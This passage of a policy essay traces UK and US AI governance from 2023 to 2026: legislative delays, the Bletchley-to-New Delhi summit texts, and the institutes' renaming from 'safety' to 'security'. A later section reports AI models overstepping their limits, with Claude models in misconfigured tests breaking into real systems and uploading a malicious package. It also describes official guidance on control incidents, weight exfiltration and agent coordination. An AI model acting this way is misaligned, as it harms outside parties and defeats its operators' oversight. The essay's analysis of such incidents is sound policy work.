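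Labour presented the plan as compatible with safety. In a letter to the chair of a Commons committee on 29 January, Kyle (2025) described it as "building on steps we are taking to ensure AI safety and boost public trust", and enclosed the final International AI Safety Report. In this account, the safety work already under way allows the government to turn to growth. According to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told MPs in July 2026 that the growth zones had attracted more than £28 billion of private money with very little public investment.

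Narayan also kept the argument about trust. After the Delhi summit in February 2026, he told a parliamentary committee that Britain would capture AI's benefits "only if people adopt it with trust", and that people too often saw innovation and safety as a trade-off (UK Parliament).

### Where legislation stood in late 2026

By October 2026 Labour had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, and still no bill on frontier models. Narayan said at the party conference that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", as Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*. He argued that Britain had already in effect banned superintelligence, because the country lacks the data centres to build it and copyright law makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a technology lawyer, replied that Narayan was overstating the law. A developer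 who trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit but is probably not committing a crime. In any case, a ban on training in Britain would not cover models that companies train abroad and sell to British users.

Narayan's tone was different in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement to Parliament on 12 October: "We cannot rely solely on the companies developing these technologies" (Narayan, 2026). He announced a team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents and promised to consider using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a measure to protect essential services. Since at least September, ministers had been exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that threaten national security (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*).

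A week later the government tabled an amendment to that bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes it as a way to learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats, with regulations and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, wrote that it went much further and would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, make them test their models and punish those that refused. A developer could be covered if, for example, an energy company relied on its model.

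These descriptions are compatible if the clause grants broad powers and leaves the details to later regulations. Smith objected that Parliament would have perhaps one day to examine it. The amendment was the closest Labour had come to keeping its 2024 promise, but it is no substitute for a general law on frontier AI. Ministers presented it as a cyber security measure, and it reaches developers through the essential services that use their models.

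The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee succeeded the committee that had questioned Narayan in July. Its 18 November report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), found that the UK "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". It identified ten gaps, including no legal power to obtain models for testing or to stop a release, and no duty to report incidents. The committee's members, from three parties, recommended targeted laws, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm and an international convention.

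The government planned to use its 2027 presidency of the Group of 20 to seek common international standards before introducing any dedicated AI law of its own, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 6 December Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, went further and rejected both a new law on frontier AI and compulsory testing before release (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). Britain would continue to rely on sector-by-sector oversight (EconoTimes, 2026, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*), as the Conservatives had proposed in 2023.

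### Waiting as policy

The best argument for what successive governments did is that it kept policy flexible. A statute drafted in early 2023 would have reflected the concerns of that spring, when the white paper's examples of AI included customer service chatbots and image generators. By October 2026 Narayan was preparing for agents that act beyond their instructions. The white paper also warned that computing power might become a less useful measure if powerful models were freely available. Britain had no AI statute to amend, while the EU was proposing by November 2025 to loosen and delay parts of its AI Act.

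Waiting also spared companies the cost of complying with rules that might turn out to be pointless, and in 2023 industry strongly supported keeping the principles non-statutory. But some businesses and regulators told ministers that the scheme might need stronger backing, and some regulators doubted that they had the legal authority to apply the principles, so the approach had not given them the clarity it promised.

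The argument for learning before legislating is weaker. Governments learn about frontier models largely from the companies that build them, and in 2024 some of those companies had not let the institute test their models before release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and a company disagree about safety. A duty to report would have helped ministers gather the evidence they said they needed. It would also have answered the charge that they were presenting delay as agility, because a government that delays legislation to learn more should be able to say what it needs to know. Ministers had promised in 2023 to decide whether to legislate based on what their monitoring showed, but they never set a date for the decision or said what findings would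 settle it.

Other critics questioned whether light regulation produces innovation. In a parliamentary debate in December 2025, a speaker who had worked for Ofcom, the communications regulator, recalled that Britain had left the internet alone "in order to support innovation". The speaker thought this had resulted in a few dominant companies, with less variety and less safety than people might want (Westminster Brief). The comparison gives the criticism some support, but large companies also came to dominate the internet through network effects, which safety regulation would not have removed. Compliance costs can also favour large firms.

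The evidence on trust partly supports both the government and its critics. Blair McDougall, a business minister, told the Business and Trade Committee in July 2026 that companies' use of AI was "often quite widespread but quite shallow", partly because people were unsure how far to trust it. So distrust had not stopped companies from trying AI, but it may have kept them from relying on it for important work. The committee's successor used the same premise to argue for binding rules. The title *Guardrails for growth* shows how far critics had adopted the government's way of arguing, with both sides now claiming to help AI spread through the economy.

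By December 2026 the government's main argument against a law had changed. In 2023 Donelan had presented Britain's freedom to act alone as an advantage, but Reynolds now argued that no country could pass such a law alone, and that Britain might lose "access to the frontier models" if it tried. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). Officials also feared that the government's testing institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The head of MI6, the foreign intelligence service, had just called for testing before release to become normal.

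Reynolds had reason to worry, since Britain has no general-purpose frontier model of its own and Narayan had ruled out spending large public sums on a language model. But the available figures do not show that a law would make much difference. Smith, who opposes the new powers, cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7 percent of model releases in the UK and 11 percent in the EU. The UK figure is only four percentage points below the EU's, and the British delays occurred without an AI act. However, this count could hide a long wait for one especially important model, and Byrne noted in July that the United States had itself recently delayed British access to some advanced models.

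The size of the risk also depends on the duty. A developer would be unlikely to give up British customers to avoid reporting an incident, but it might well release a model elsewhere first if a British regulator could hold it back for months.

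## "Opportunity" in place of safety at the 2025 Paris summit and after

Rishi Sunak's government brought the term "pro-innovation" into diplomacy in November 2023, when it hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Governments met again in Seoul in May 2024, in Paris in February 2025 and in New Delhi in February 2026. The New Delhi summit was the first in the Global South, according to Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

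The summits' titles are a poor guide to what governments agreed. The hosts changed the title each time, from AI Safety Summit to AI Seoul Summit, AI Action Summit and AI Impact Summit. They dropped "Safety" at the second summit, in Seoul, yet ministers there described dangerous models in more detail than governments did at any other summit.

### Four declarations compared

The clauses below come from *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the three Seoul texts in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), published by the Embassy of India in Belgrade. The Paris clauses appear in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* and in a Tech Policy Press opinion article, *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris.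 Good Riddance*.

| Summit | Severe risk | Safety | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" | AI should be developed and used "in a manner that is safe" | Countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach |
| Seoul, 2024 | "severe risks" from help with chemical or biological weapons, and from models able to "evade human oversight" | "safety, innovation, and inclusivity are interrelated goals" | Policy should "foster safe, innovative and inclusive" AI ecosystems |
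| Paris, 2025 | No clause on catastrophic harm | AI should be "safe" as well as "secure and trustworthy" | "making innovation in AI thrive by enabling conditions for its development" |
| New Delhi, 2026 | No clause on severe harm | "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" | Wide adoption has "unprecedented potential to drive economic and social development" |

At Bletchley, governments endorsed innovation and warned of catastrophe in the same document. Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the EU acknowledged that people might misuse the most capable models, or that developers might fail to keep them aligned with human intent. They also agreed that regulation should be "pro-innovation", a term the British hosts already used for their own policy, and that it should maximise AI's benefits while taking its risks into account.

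In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU presented safety as a contribution to innovation, calling it "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation" in an annex to their declaration. They left discussion of the dangers to a longer ministerial statement, which 27 countries and the EU backed the next day. The ministers described two kinds of severe risk. A model might give real help to groups seeking chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

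The Paris statement dropped the discussion of AI's dangers, but its signatories still asked for AI that is "safe". CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, an analysis from a Washington think tank, therefore goes too far in suggesting that the concept of safety disappeared from the official documents. However, the concrete actions that CSIS lists are a platform and incubator for public interest AI, more work on AI's environmental impact and a network of observatories to study jobs. None of them addresses the thresholds that ministers had discussed in Seoul.

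In New Delhi, governments dropped the words "safe" and "safety" altogether and headed the relevant section of their declaration "Secure and Trusted AI". At Bletchley, they had called "deepening our understanding of these potential risks" and of ways to address them "especially urgent". In New Delhi, they wrote that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important". They kept the claim about trust, but now said that security, instead of safety, builds trust and brings economic benefits. They also used the word "voluntary" ten times.

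Negotiators had settled on this language before the summit opened. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft dated 10 February, contains the same section word for word, but does not show who proposed it. The embassy lists 87 countries as endorsers, including the United States, the United Kingdom, China, Russia and Iran. Governments with such different positions can sign a text that commits them to little, so the long list is weak evidence of shared policy.

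### Vance's case against "hand-wringing"

Vice President JD Vance told the Paris delegates that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity", not AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He made four main points, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025): American AI would remain the world's gold standard, excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", AI had to stay free of ideological bias, and the administration would steer it towards creating jobs.

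Vance spoke only briefly about safety, saying that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. Joe Biden's officials and the British government had denied that safety and innovation compete. Vance accepted that they do, at least for leaders' attention, and chose innovation. He presented caution as a problem that lighter regulation would solve.

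Near the end, he said that not all concerns about safety would "go out the window, but focus matters". The BBC reported that he put "pro-growth AI policies" ahead of safety, which is accurate about his priorities but omits this reservation.

Vance's most substantial argument was that incumbents, the companies that already dominate a market, are often the ones who demand regulation most aggressively. When one of them asks for safety rules, he said, governments should consider whether the rules serve the public or the company. The argument has a basis in economics, since a large firm can spread the fixed cost of compliance over many customers and a start-up cannot. But it depends on whom a rule covers. The thresholds for Biden's reporting duty were so high that it had put no burden on the "startups and the grad students" whom Vance wanted to protect. Vance named no company and no safety rule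 that had shut out a competitor.

The two regulations Vance named were European, and neither is mainly about the safety of AI models. He complained that the EU's Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, makes companies police "so-called misinformation", and that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, burdens small firms with legal costs. He did not mention the EU's AI Act, the testing of models before release, the US AI Safety Institute or the summit's statement, which his government was refusing to sign.

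Biden had argued that safeguards would lead the public to trust AI. Vance also appealed to trust, but he meant trust between countries, which he said required international rules under which governments encourage AI rather than strangle it. On this view, regulation can destroy trust by making a country a worse partner.

He acknowledged several dangers, nearly all involving hostile people. He said authoritarian governments had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance, censorship and propaganda. He promised to protect American AI and chips from "theft and misuse" and to stop adversaries from acquiring capabilities "that threaten all of our people". He also warned that dominant companies might use AI to control what people think.

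Vance closed by describing how his hosts had let him hold the sabre of the Marquis de Lafayette, the French officer who fought in the American Revolution. He compared AI to such weapons, which are "dangerous in the wrong hands" and serve liberty in the right ones. The comparison fits theft and misuse well, because a sabre does nothing until someone picks it up. But like the rest of his account of risk, it leaves out the models that ministers had worried about in Seoul, which might deceive the people in charge of them.

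### Two refusals and their reasons

About 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris statement. The United States and the United Kingdom did not, "apparently for contrary reasons", as the Law Gazette put it.

The US government declined to explain its reasons, so they are known only second-hand. CSIS relayed reports that US officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. This fits Vance's complaint about "ahistorical social agendas" in AI. It also fits the US endorsement, a year later, of a New Delhi declaration that contains neither "inclusive" nor "diversity".

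A spokesperson explaining why Britain had not signed the summit statement told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the text but thought it offered too little "practical clarity" on global governance and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". Downing Street said the statement did not reflect the British position on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). In July, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated the objections about governance and security in answer to a question from a member of the House of Lords. She added that Britain had signed separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

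Neither the United States nor Britain publicly objected to the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy". The United States reportedly objected to how much the text said about other matters, and Britain thought it didn't say enough about security.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the British government disagreed with. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. But UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, welcomed the refusal and gave the chance to keep working closely with American partners as one reason.

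Britain's endorsement of the New Delhi declaration, alongside the United States, adds to the doubt. The declaration lacks the practical detail on global governance that Britain had asked for in Paris, and its section on security does not address any hard questions. If Britain had refused the Paris text purely on its merits, it would have had similar grounds to refuse this one. Ministers may have valued the new emphasis on security enough to overlook how thin that section was, but it seems at least as likely that they wanted to stay close to American policy.

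### The critics and the hosts

Safety researchers criticized the Paris text before anyone signed it. Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* reports that the publication leaked a draft the week before. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, called the draft's failure to address catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". The final version was identical. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from technology, urged countries not to sign.

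Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, had just coordinated the first International AI Safety Report, which about 100 experts contributed to. He wrote on X that AI's major risks were close enough that leaders had to take them "much more seriously", as Axios reported in *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025). Discussion of his report, and of losing control of advanced models, took place largely at side events.

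Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". In a statement published by Anthropic, he asked governments to enforce transparency about companies' safety plans and to help measure dangerous capabilities, with outside evaluators involved. This was close to what Vance had warned about, because a leading developer was asking for safety rules. But at least sixteen companies had already voluntarily committed to follow such plans, so a law limited to developers of that size would mostly require them to keep their promises. Amodei also shared part of Vance's outlook, listing as the first of his three priorities that democracies stay ahead of authoritarian states.

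Russell put the compatibility claim most boldly when he said, "You cannot have innovation without safety." Taken literally, this is wrong, since companies were releasing new models every few months without the safeguards he wanted. It is more plausible as a forecast that one serious accident could turn the public and governments against the whole industry. Preventing a catastrophe would be worth some lost innovation, so the case for safety at Paris did not depend on the literal claim.

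Other critics were glad to see the old agenda go. The Tech Policy Press article treated catastrophic risks as far-fetched and regretted that the United States and Britain had not signed the statement, because their signatures would have helped to push such concerns aside. *The Paris AI Summit*, by the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green, also welcomed the move away from "AI safety" rhetoric focused on existential threats, but it too called the summit a missed opportunity. The summit thus disappointed both people who wanted more attention to catastrophe and people who wanted less. Their criticisms cannot all be right, but together they suggest that the statement offered little that any group could use.

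The French hosts had deliberately widened the agenda. Anne Bouverot, President Emmanuel Macron's envoy for the summit, made safety one of five themes, alongside AI for the public good, work, global governance, and innovation and culture. She said there was no evidence at that time of a risk that AI would escape human control, and she thought Bletchley had taken place at a moment of science-fiction excitement. The wider agenda suited a much larger meeting, with more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, compared with about 100 participants at Bletchley.

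Bouverot's argument about priorities is reasonable, since many of the countries in Paris had no frontier developer and had more immediate reasons to care about jobs and access. Her argument about evidence is weaker. Governments often prepare for dangers before they occur, and Amodei's statement cited Anthropic research in which models deceived their users and pursued goals in unintended ways. These findings do not prove that a model will escape control, but they are evidence about the risk.

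Macron defended regulation as necessary for growth. "We need these rules for AI to move forward," he said, according to the BBC. DW reported that he also wanted less red tape but still argued for "trustworthy AI". France announced investment commitments of more than €109 billion at the summit. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford, saw a major shift from risk and safety to opportunity at the event (Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*). *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, more harshly described a pivot to "boosterism".

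### The EU simplifies its rules

Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, spoke directly after Vance, who did not stay for her speech. Her message was closer to his than his departure suggests. She told the delegates that leadership in AI was still "up for grabs" and announced a further €50 billion, bringing planned European investment to €200 billion.

Shortly afterwards the Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive, which would have made it easier to sue companies for harm involving AI. According to *World Powers Move to Lighten AI Regulation*, the decision followed criticism from industry leaders and politicians, including Vance, who argued that excessive regulation deters investment without making people safer. This sequence does not prove that Vance persuaded the Commission, and he had not mentioned the directive in Paris. The directive also differed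 from the rules that most worry developers, because it would have improved injured people's chances of compensation without requiring companies to get permission before releasing a model.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify several digital laws, and the EU had finalised it by the summer of 2026. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the package defers the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. These systems are used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit and policing. The Act's transparency rules, under which people should be told when they are dealing with AI, took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned.

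European officials therefore reduced the regulatory burden while keeping the law and the language of trustworthy AI. The postponed duties remain in the statute, with a date for taking effect. Companies have more time to prepare, while people unfairly rejected by hiring systems must wait another 16 months for the law's protection. The delay also gives opponents of the rules more time to seek further changes.

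### From "AI opportunity" to child safety in 2026

Vance's phrase appeared in the title of the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, from a summit on supply chains for chips, AI and minerals that the US State Department held in Washington on 25 and 26 June 2026. In the version from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the United States and 34 other countries signed the statement. Its first priority has the heading "Promoting Pro-innovation Regulation", a term from the British white paper of 2023, which had attached five principles to it, beginning with safety. The signatories attached no principles to the term and did not mention safety or risk. They promised a "pro-growth regulatory environment" in which companies can "test, deploy, and scale secure and trusted AI ecosystems".

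The statement uses "trusted" six times, mostly in a sense that Biden's officials had not intended. It refers to trusted partnership, trusted semiconductors and trusted connectivity, so the word mainly describes suppliers from friendly countries. A buyer can tell whether a product is trusted in this sense from where it comes from, without knowing how a model behaves.

Leaders had returned to safety ten days earlier at the G7 summit in Évian, France, but chiefly to the safety of children. One of their nine declarations called for a safer digital space for minors, with commitments to safety by design, age-appropriate chatbots, and joint action against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. In Paris, Macron had already named the protection of children and teenagers as part of the European model for AI. Harm to children has obvious victims, and preventing it has support across parties, so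 a government can regulate for child safety without appearing hostile to innovation.

The G7's earlier work on frontier models, the Hiroshima Process, had produced a code of conduct in 2023. Officials had updated its reporting framework only a month earlier, but the leaders' texts did not mention it. The leaders did discuss sharing information about AI incidents and invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies to a working lunch.

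On 6 and 7 July, all 193 UN member states met companies, researchers and campaigners in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. One of its four themes was "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", the fuller phrase used in the General Assembly's 2024 resolution. The American representative, Katie Strickland of the White House science office, spoke instead about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The EU's representative called for an independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom.

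More than 1,500 written submissions preceded the meeting, and they show a division that the official theme does not reflect. According to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group whose first priority was capacity-building, which means helping countries acquire the skills and equipment to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. The submissions came from people who chose to write, so they do not measure public opinion. But the result helps explain why diplomats who want many signatures write about access and growth.

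Severe risk featured most prominently in the work of scientists. A UN panel of 40 experts, co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, presented its first report in Geneva. The panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. It also warned that by the time the evidence of harm is clear, it may be too late to act, which is an answer to Bouverot's argument in Paris. The co-chairs declined to recommend any policy because they feared politicising the evidence. The General Assembly has given the panel a three-year term but has so far provided for only one more session of the dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

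## From "safety" to "security" in the names and work of government institutes

Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute in November 2023 to test the kind of systems that later worried the UN panel. By June 2025 both governments had dropped "safety" from the name. Britain replaced it with "security", while the American office became a center for "standards and innovation", although most of its listed tasks concerned security. The change matters because "safety" and "security" describe different work, though the difference is less clear than the names suggest.

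### Harm with and without an enemy

Unlike a safety failure, a security failure requires a hostile person. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works for American intelligence agencies, divides AI incidents this way in slides on incident response. The unintentional failures it lists include unauthorised decisions, discrimination and user error. The intentional ones include data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the material a model learns from, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave.

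The gravest safety failure is loss of control. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a situation in which human oversight "fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI", with unintended and possibly catastrophic results.

In October 2026, American agencies distinguished more exactly between AI control incidents and cybersecurity incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is voluntary guidance from NIST (the Commerce Department's testing office), the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It defines an "SI control incident" (SI is the new federal abbreviation for AI) as one in which an AI agent takes significant "uninstructed actions" that get around its operator's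 explicit or implied limits. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. The AI system is the source of the problem in a control incident, whereas a computer system or its information is the target in a cybersecurity incident.

Because one definition concerns the source and the other the target, a single event can meet both.

| Event | Control incident? | Cybersecurity incident? |
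|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's network | No, a person directed it | Yes |
| An attacker hides commands in a web page, and an agent that reads the page leaks files | No, the attacker directed it | Yes |
| An agent breaks into a company's network on nobody's instructions | Yes | Yes |
| An agent makes a payment that nobody authorised | Yes | Not necessarily |

Safety and security also share methods. A developer who restricts an agent's access to files, monitors its network traffic and can shut it down quickly has some protection both from an intruder who hijacks the agent and from the agent itself. Tests of hacking ability serve both purposes because a model that can hack is dangerous if a criminal uses it or if it oversteps its limits.

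Some safety work has no equivalent in security. Alignment research tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend, which better security does not achieve. Testing for unfair treatment of women or minorities also falls outside security, unless an enemy has caused the unfairness. These are the two areas to watch when a government renames its institute.

### Test models that entered real systems

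In the summer of 2026, AI developers reported hard cases for the distinction between safety and security. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. British government testers reported a separate case. According to CNN and The Indian Express, Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

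When an AI system breaks into a company's network and no hostile person is involved, the company still regards the intrusion as a security incident, as it would with any intruder. Judged by its cause, the same intrusion is a safety failure.

It is less clear whether the models acted without instructions, because the testers had asked them to attack something and had misinformed them about where they were. Anthropic did not accept that the fault was entirely human. It judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, although it found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

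The agencies' definition supports Anthropic's reading. Their examples of control incidents include an agent "exploiting a weakness or misconfiguration introduced by human error", so an operator's mistake does not excuse the agent's conduct. If a model had no sign that its target was real, the incident would be an ordinary accident, which would still be a safety problem but would reveal little about the model's goals.

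How officials classify such an event affects what they fix. If they treat it purely as a breach, they would close the connection and help the victim repair its systems. Treating it as a safety failure would lead them to also ask why the model carried on, since the next test might have a different flaw.

NIST, NSA and CISA recommend steps of both kinds in their ten practices. They advise operators to tell agents clearly what is out of bounds, limit communication between agents to prevent "unauthorized coordination", and watch for channels through which a model could copy its own weights. They also advise operators to expect agents to find and exploit security flaws frequently. The agencies recommend outside auditors, reports to government and public disclosure. They define a near-miss as an event that could foreseeably have become a control incident, so that developers can learn from failures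 that hurt nobody.

*US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) described the same practices in language much closer to that of AI safety campaigners. The agencies had expressed a similar fear in drier terms.

### Britain drops bias and adds crime

The British institute grew out of a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government had set up earlier in 2023 with £100 million. Ministers founded the institute that November to test advanced models, do basic research on safety, and share information with other governments and researchers. Its work included security from the start, since the planned tests covered dangerous abilities such as help with weapons, effects on society, the strength of models' safeguards, and loss of control.

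Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the new name, the AI Security Institute, at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit at which Vance had put opportunity ahead of safety. The institute would focus on serious risks with security implications. The government's examples were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office.

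The government also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A discriminatory flaw that the institute might have found before a model's release is therefore more likely to reach the public. The equality regulator does not have the institute's access to unreleased models, though ministers could argue that it already has powers over discriminatory software.

The examples in the announcement all involve people using AI to do harm, not models escaping their developers' control. Yet Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, and on loss of control he was largely right. The institute's May 2025 research agenda included autonomous systems, methods of controlling them, and alignment. In July, five months after dropping "safety" from its name, the institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside research on alignment, one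 of the core problems of AI safety. Its partners included Canada's AI safety institute and Anthropic.

The institute's research therefore matched the announcement on bias but not on loss of control. Ministers had ruled out work on bias by name but had only left loss of control off a list of examples, which may have allowed the institute's scientists to continue studying it.

### The American task list

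The Biden administration announced its institute during the Bletchley summit. This institute too worked on security before its name changed. Its first draft guideline, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), concerned people who misuse powerful models. SIIA's *Request for Comment on NIST 800-1* (2024), a letter about the draft from a trade association of nearly 400 companies in the information business, is addressed to the director of what was then still called an AI *safety* institute.

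When Lutnick renamed the office in June 2025, he complained of regulation in the guise of national security, but the more lasting part of his announcement was a list of six tasks. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the office's current web page, has the list in this form:

- Develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry to write voluntary standards.
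- Make voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified tests of abilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on "demonstrable risks".
- Assess American and rival countries' systems, the adoption of foreign systems and the state of international competition.
- Look for security weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' systems, including backdoors and "other covert, malicious behavior".
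- Coordinate tests with the military, the intelligence agencies and other departments.
- Represent the country abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, and secure American dominance of international standards.

Covert behaviour appears only in the item on adversaries' systems. An official who read this literally could conclude that the office should examine a Chinese model that deceives its users, but not an American one. The second task could still cover American models. Lutnick presumably chose the word "demonstrable" to exclude speculative dangers, and in 2025 many people would have counted loss of control among them. After the intrusions of 2026, an official could cite four disclosed cases from Anthropic alone to argue that the danger is demonstrable, and the office's work could widen again as evidence accumulates.

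The sixth task is awkward for a testing body because its staff must examine American models for dangers and also argue abroad against rules for the same models. A finding that an American model is dangerous would help foreign governments that want such rules. NIST has long combined measurement with support for American industry, but unlike most of what it measures, AI models can break into computer networks.

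### How CAISI became CAISSI

The second name change came from a general instruction about vocabulary. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed the order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), hours after a White House lunch on AI risks with nearly two dozen technology leaders (Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, 2026).

*Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an order requiring agencies to use "super intelligence" or "SI" in letters, press statements, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing rules, contracts and grants are exempt, and the order applies only as far as the law allows. SI means whatever federal law already defines as AI. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress and advise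 whether it should replace the one in statute.

Trump had tried the name out a week earlier at the UN General Assembly, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then polled his followers on Truth Social, his social network, and "super intelligence" beat "superior intelligence" with 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes. According to Stanciuc, the order cites no other consultation.

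Politico called the order an attempt to rebrand the technology "amid calls to rein in its development", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026). That is plausible given the timing. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that Vice President Vance, on the same day, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. But the new term was an odd choice if the aim was to calm people, because researchers who worry about AI have long used "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than humans. It makes the technology sound more impressive and, to some people, more alarming.

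Trump's order also blurs a useful distinction by applying the term "super intelligence" to any system that meets the existing legal definition of AI, even a spam filter. Congress would need another term if it wanted a special rule for systems that surpass humans. Some experts consider "super intelligence" more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026) in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. In *Announcing FAI's Super Intelligence Team*, Hammond welcomed the term on behalf of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that renamed its own AI programme in November. But he reserved it for persistent, goal-directed agents that outperform human experts in several respects, and contrasted these with spam filters and chess engines.

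NIST complied quickly. Its general page on AI, now called NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), was last edited on 30 September, the day after the order. On 16 October the testing office issued its incident practices under the name CAISSI. The National Security Agency's AI center also became the Super Intelligence Security Center, as it is called in a press release from the NSA (2026).

The six tasks stayed the same, with "SI" in place of "AI", so the change from CAISI to CAISSI looks like a by-product of the order rather than the result of any review of the office. The changeover was also incomplete, as NIST's page on super intelligence still links to the "AI Risk Management Framework" and CAISSI's page carries an assessment with "CAISI" in its title.

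### Staff who report to the White House

The planned change in who directs the center's staff matters more than the extra letter in its name. On 12 October Reuters, citing the news site The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A Commerce Department official said that Lutnick had invited both men to co-manage the center six months earlier. A White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department.

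An Associated Press report carried by ABC News on 8 November describes a looser arrangement. Two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff, said that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The accounts may describe stages of the same change. Either way, it had become hard to tell who had authority over CAISSI, which the Associated Press called an independent division of the Commerce Department.

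Critics told the Associated Press they feared politics might affect decisions on everything from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to set policy. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

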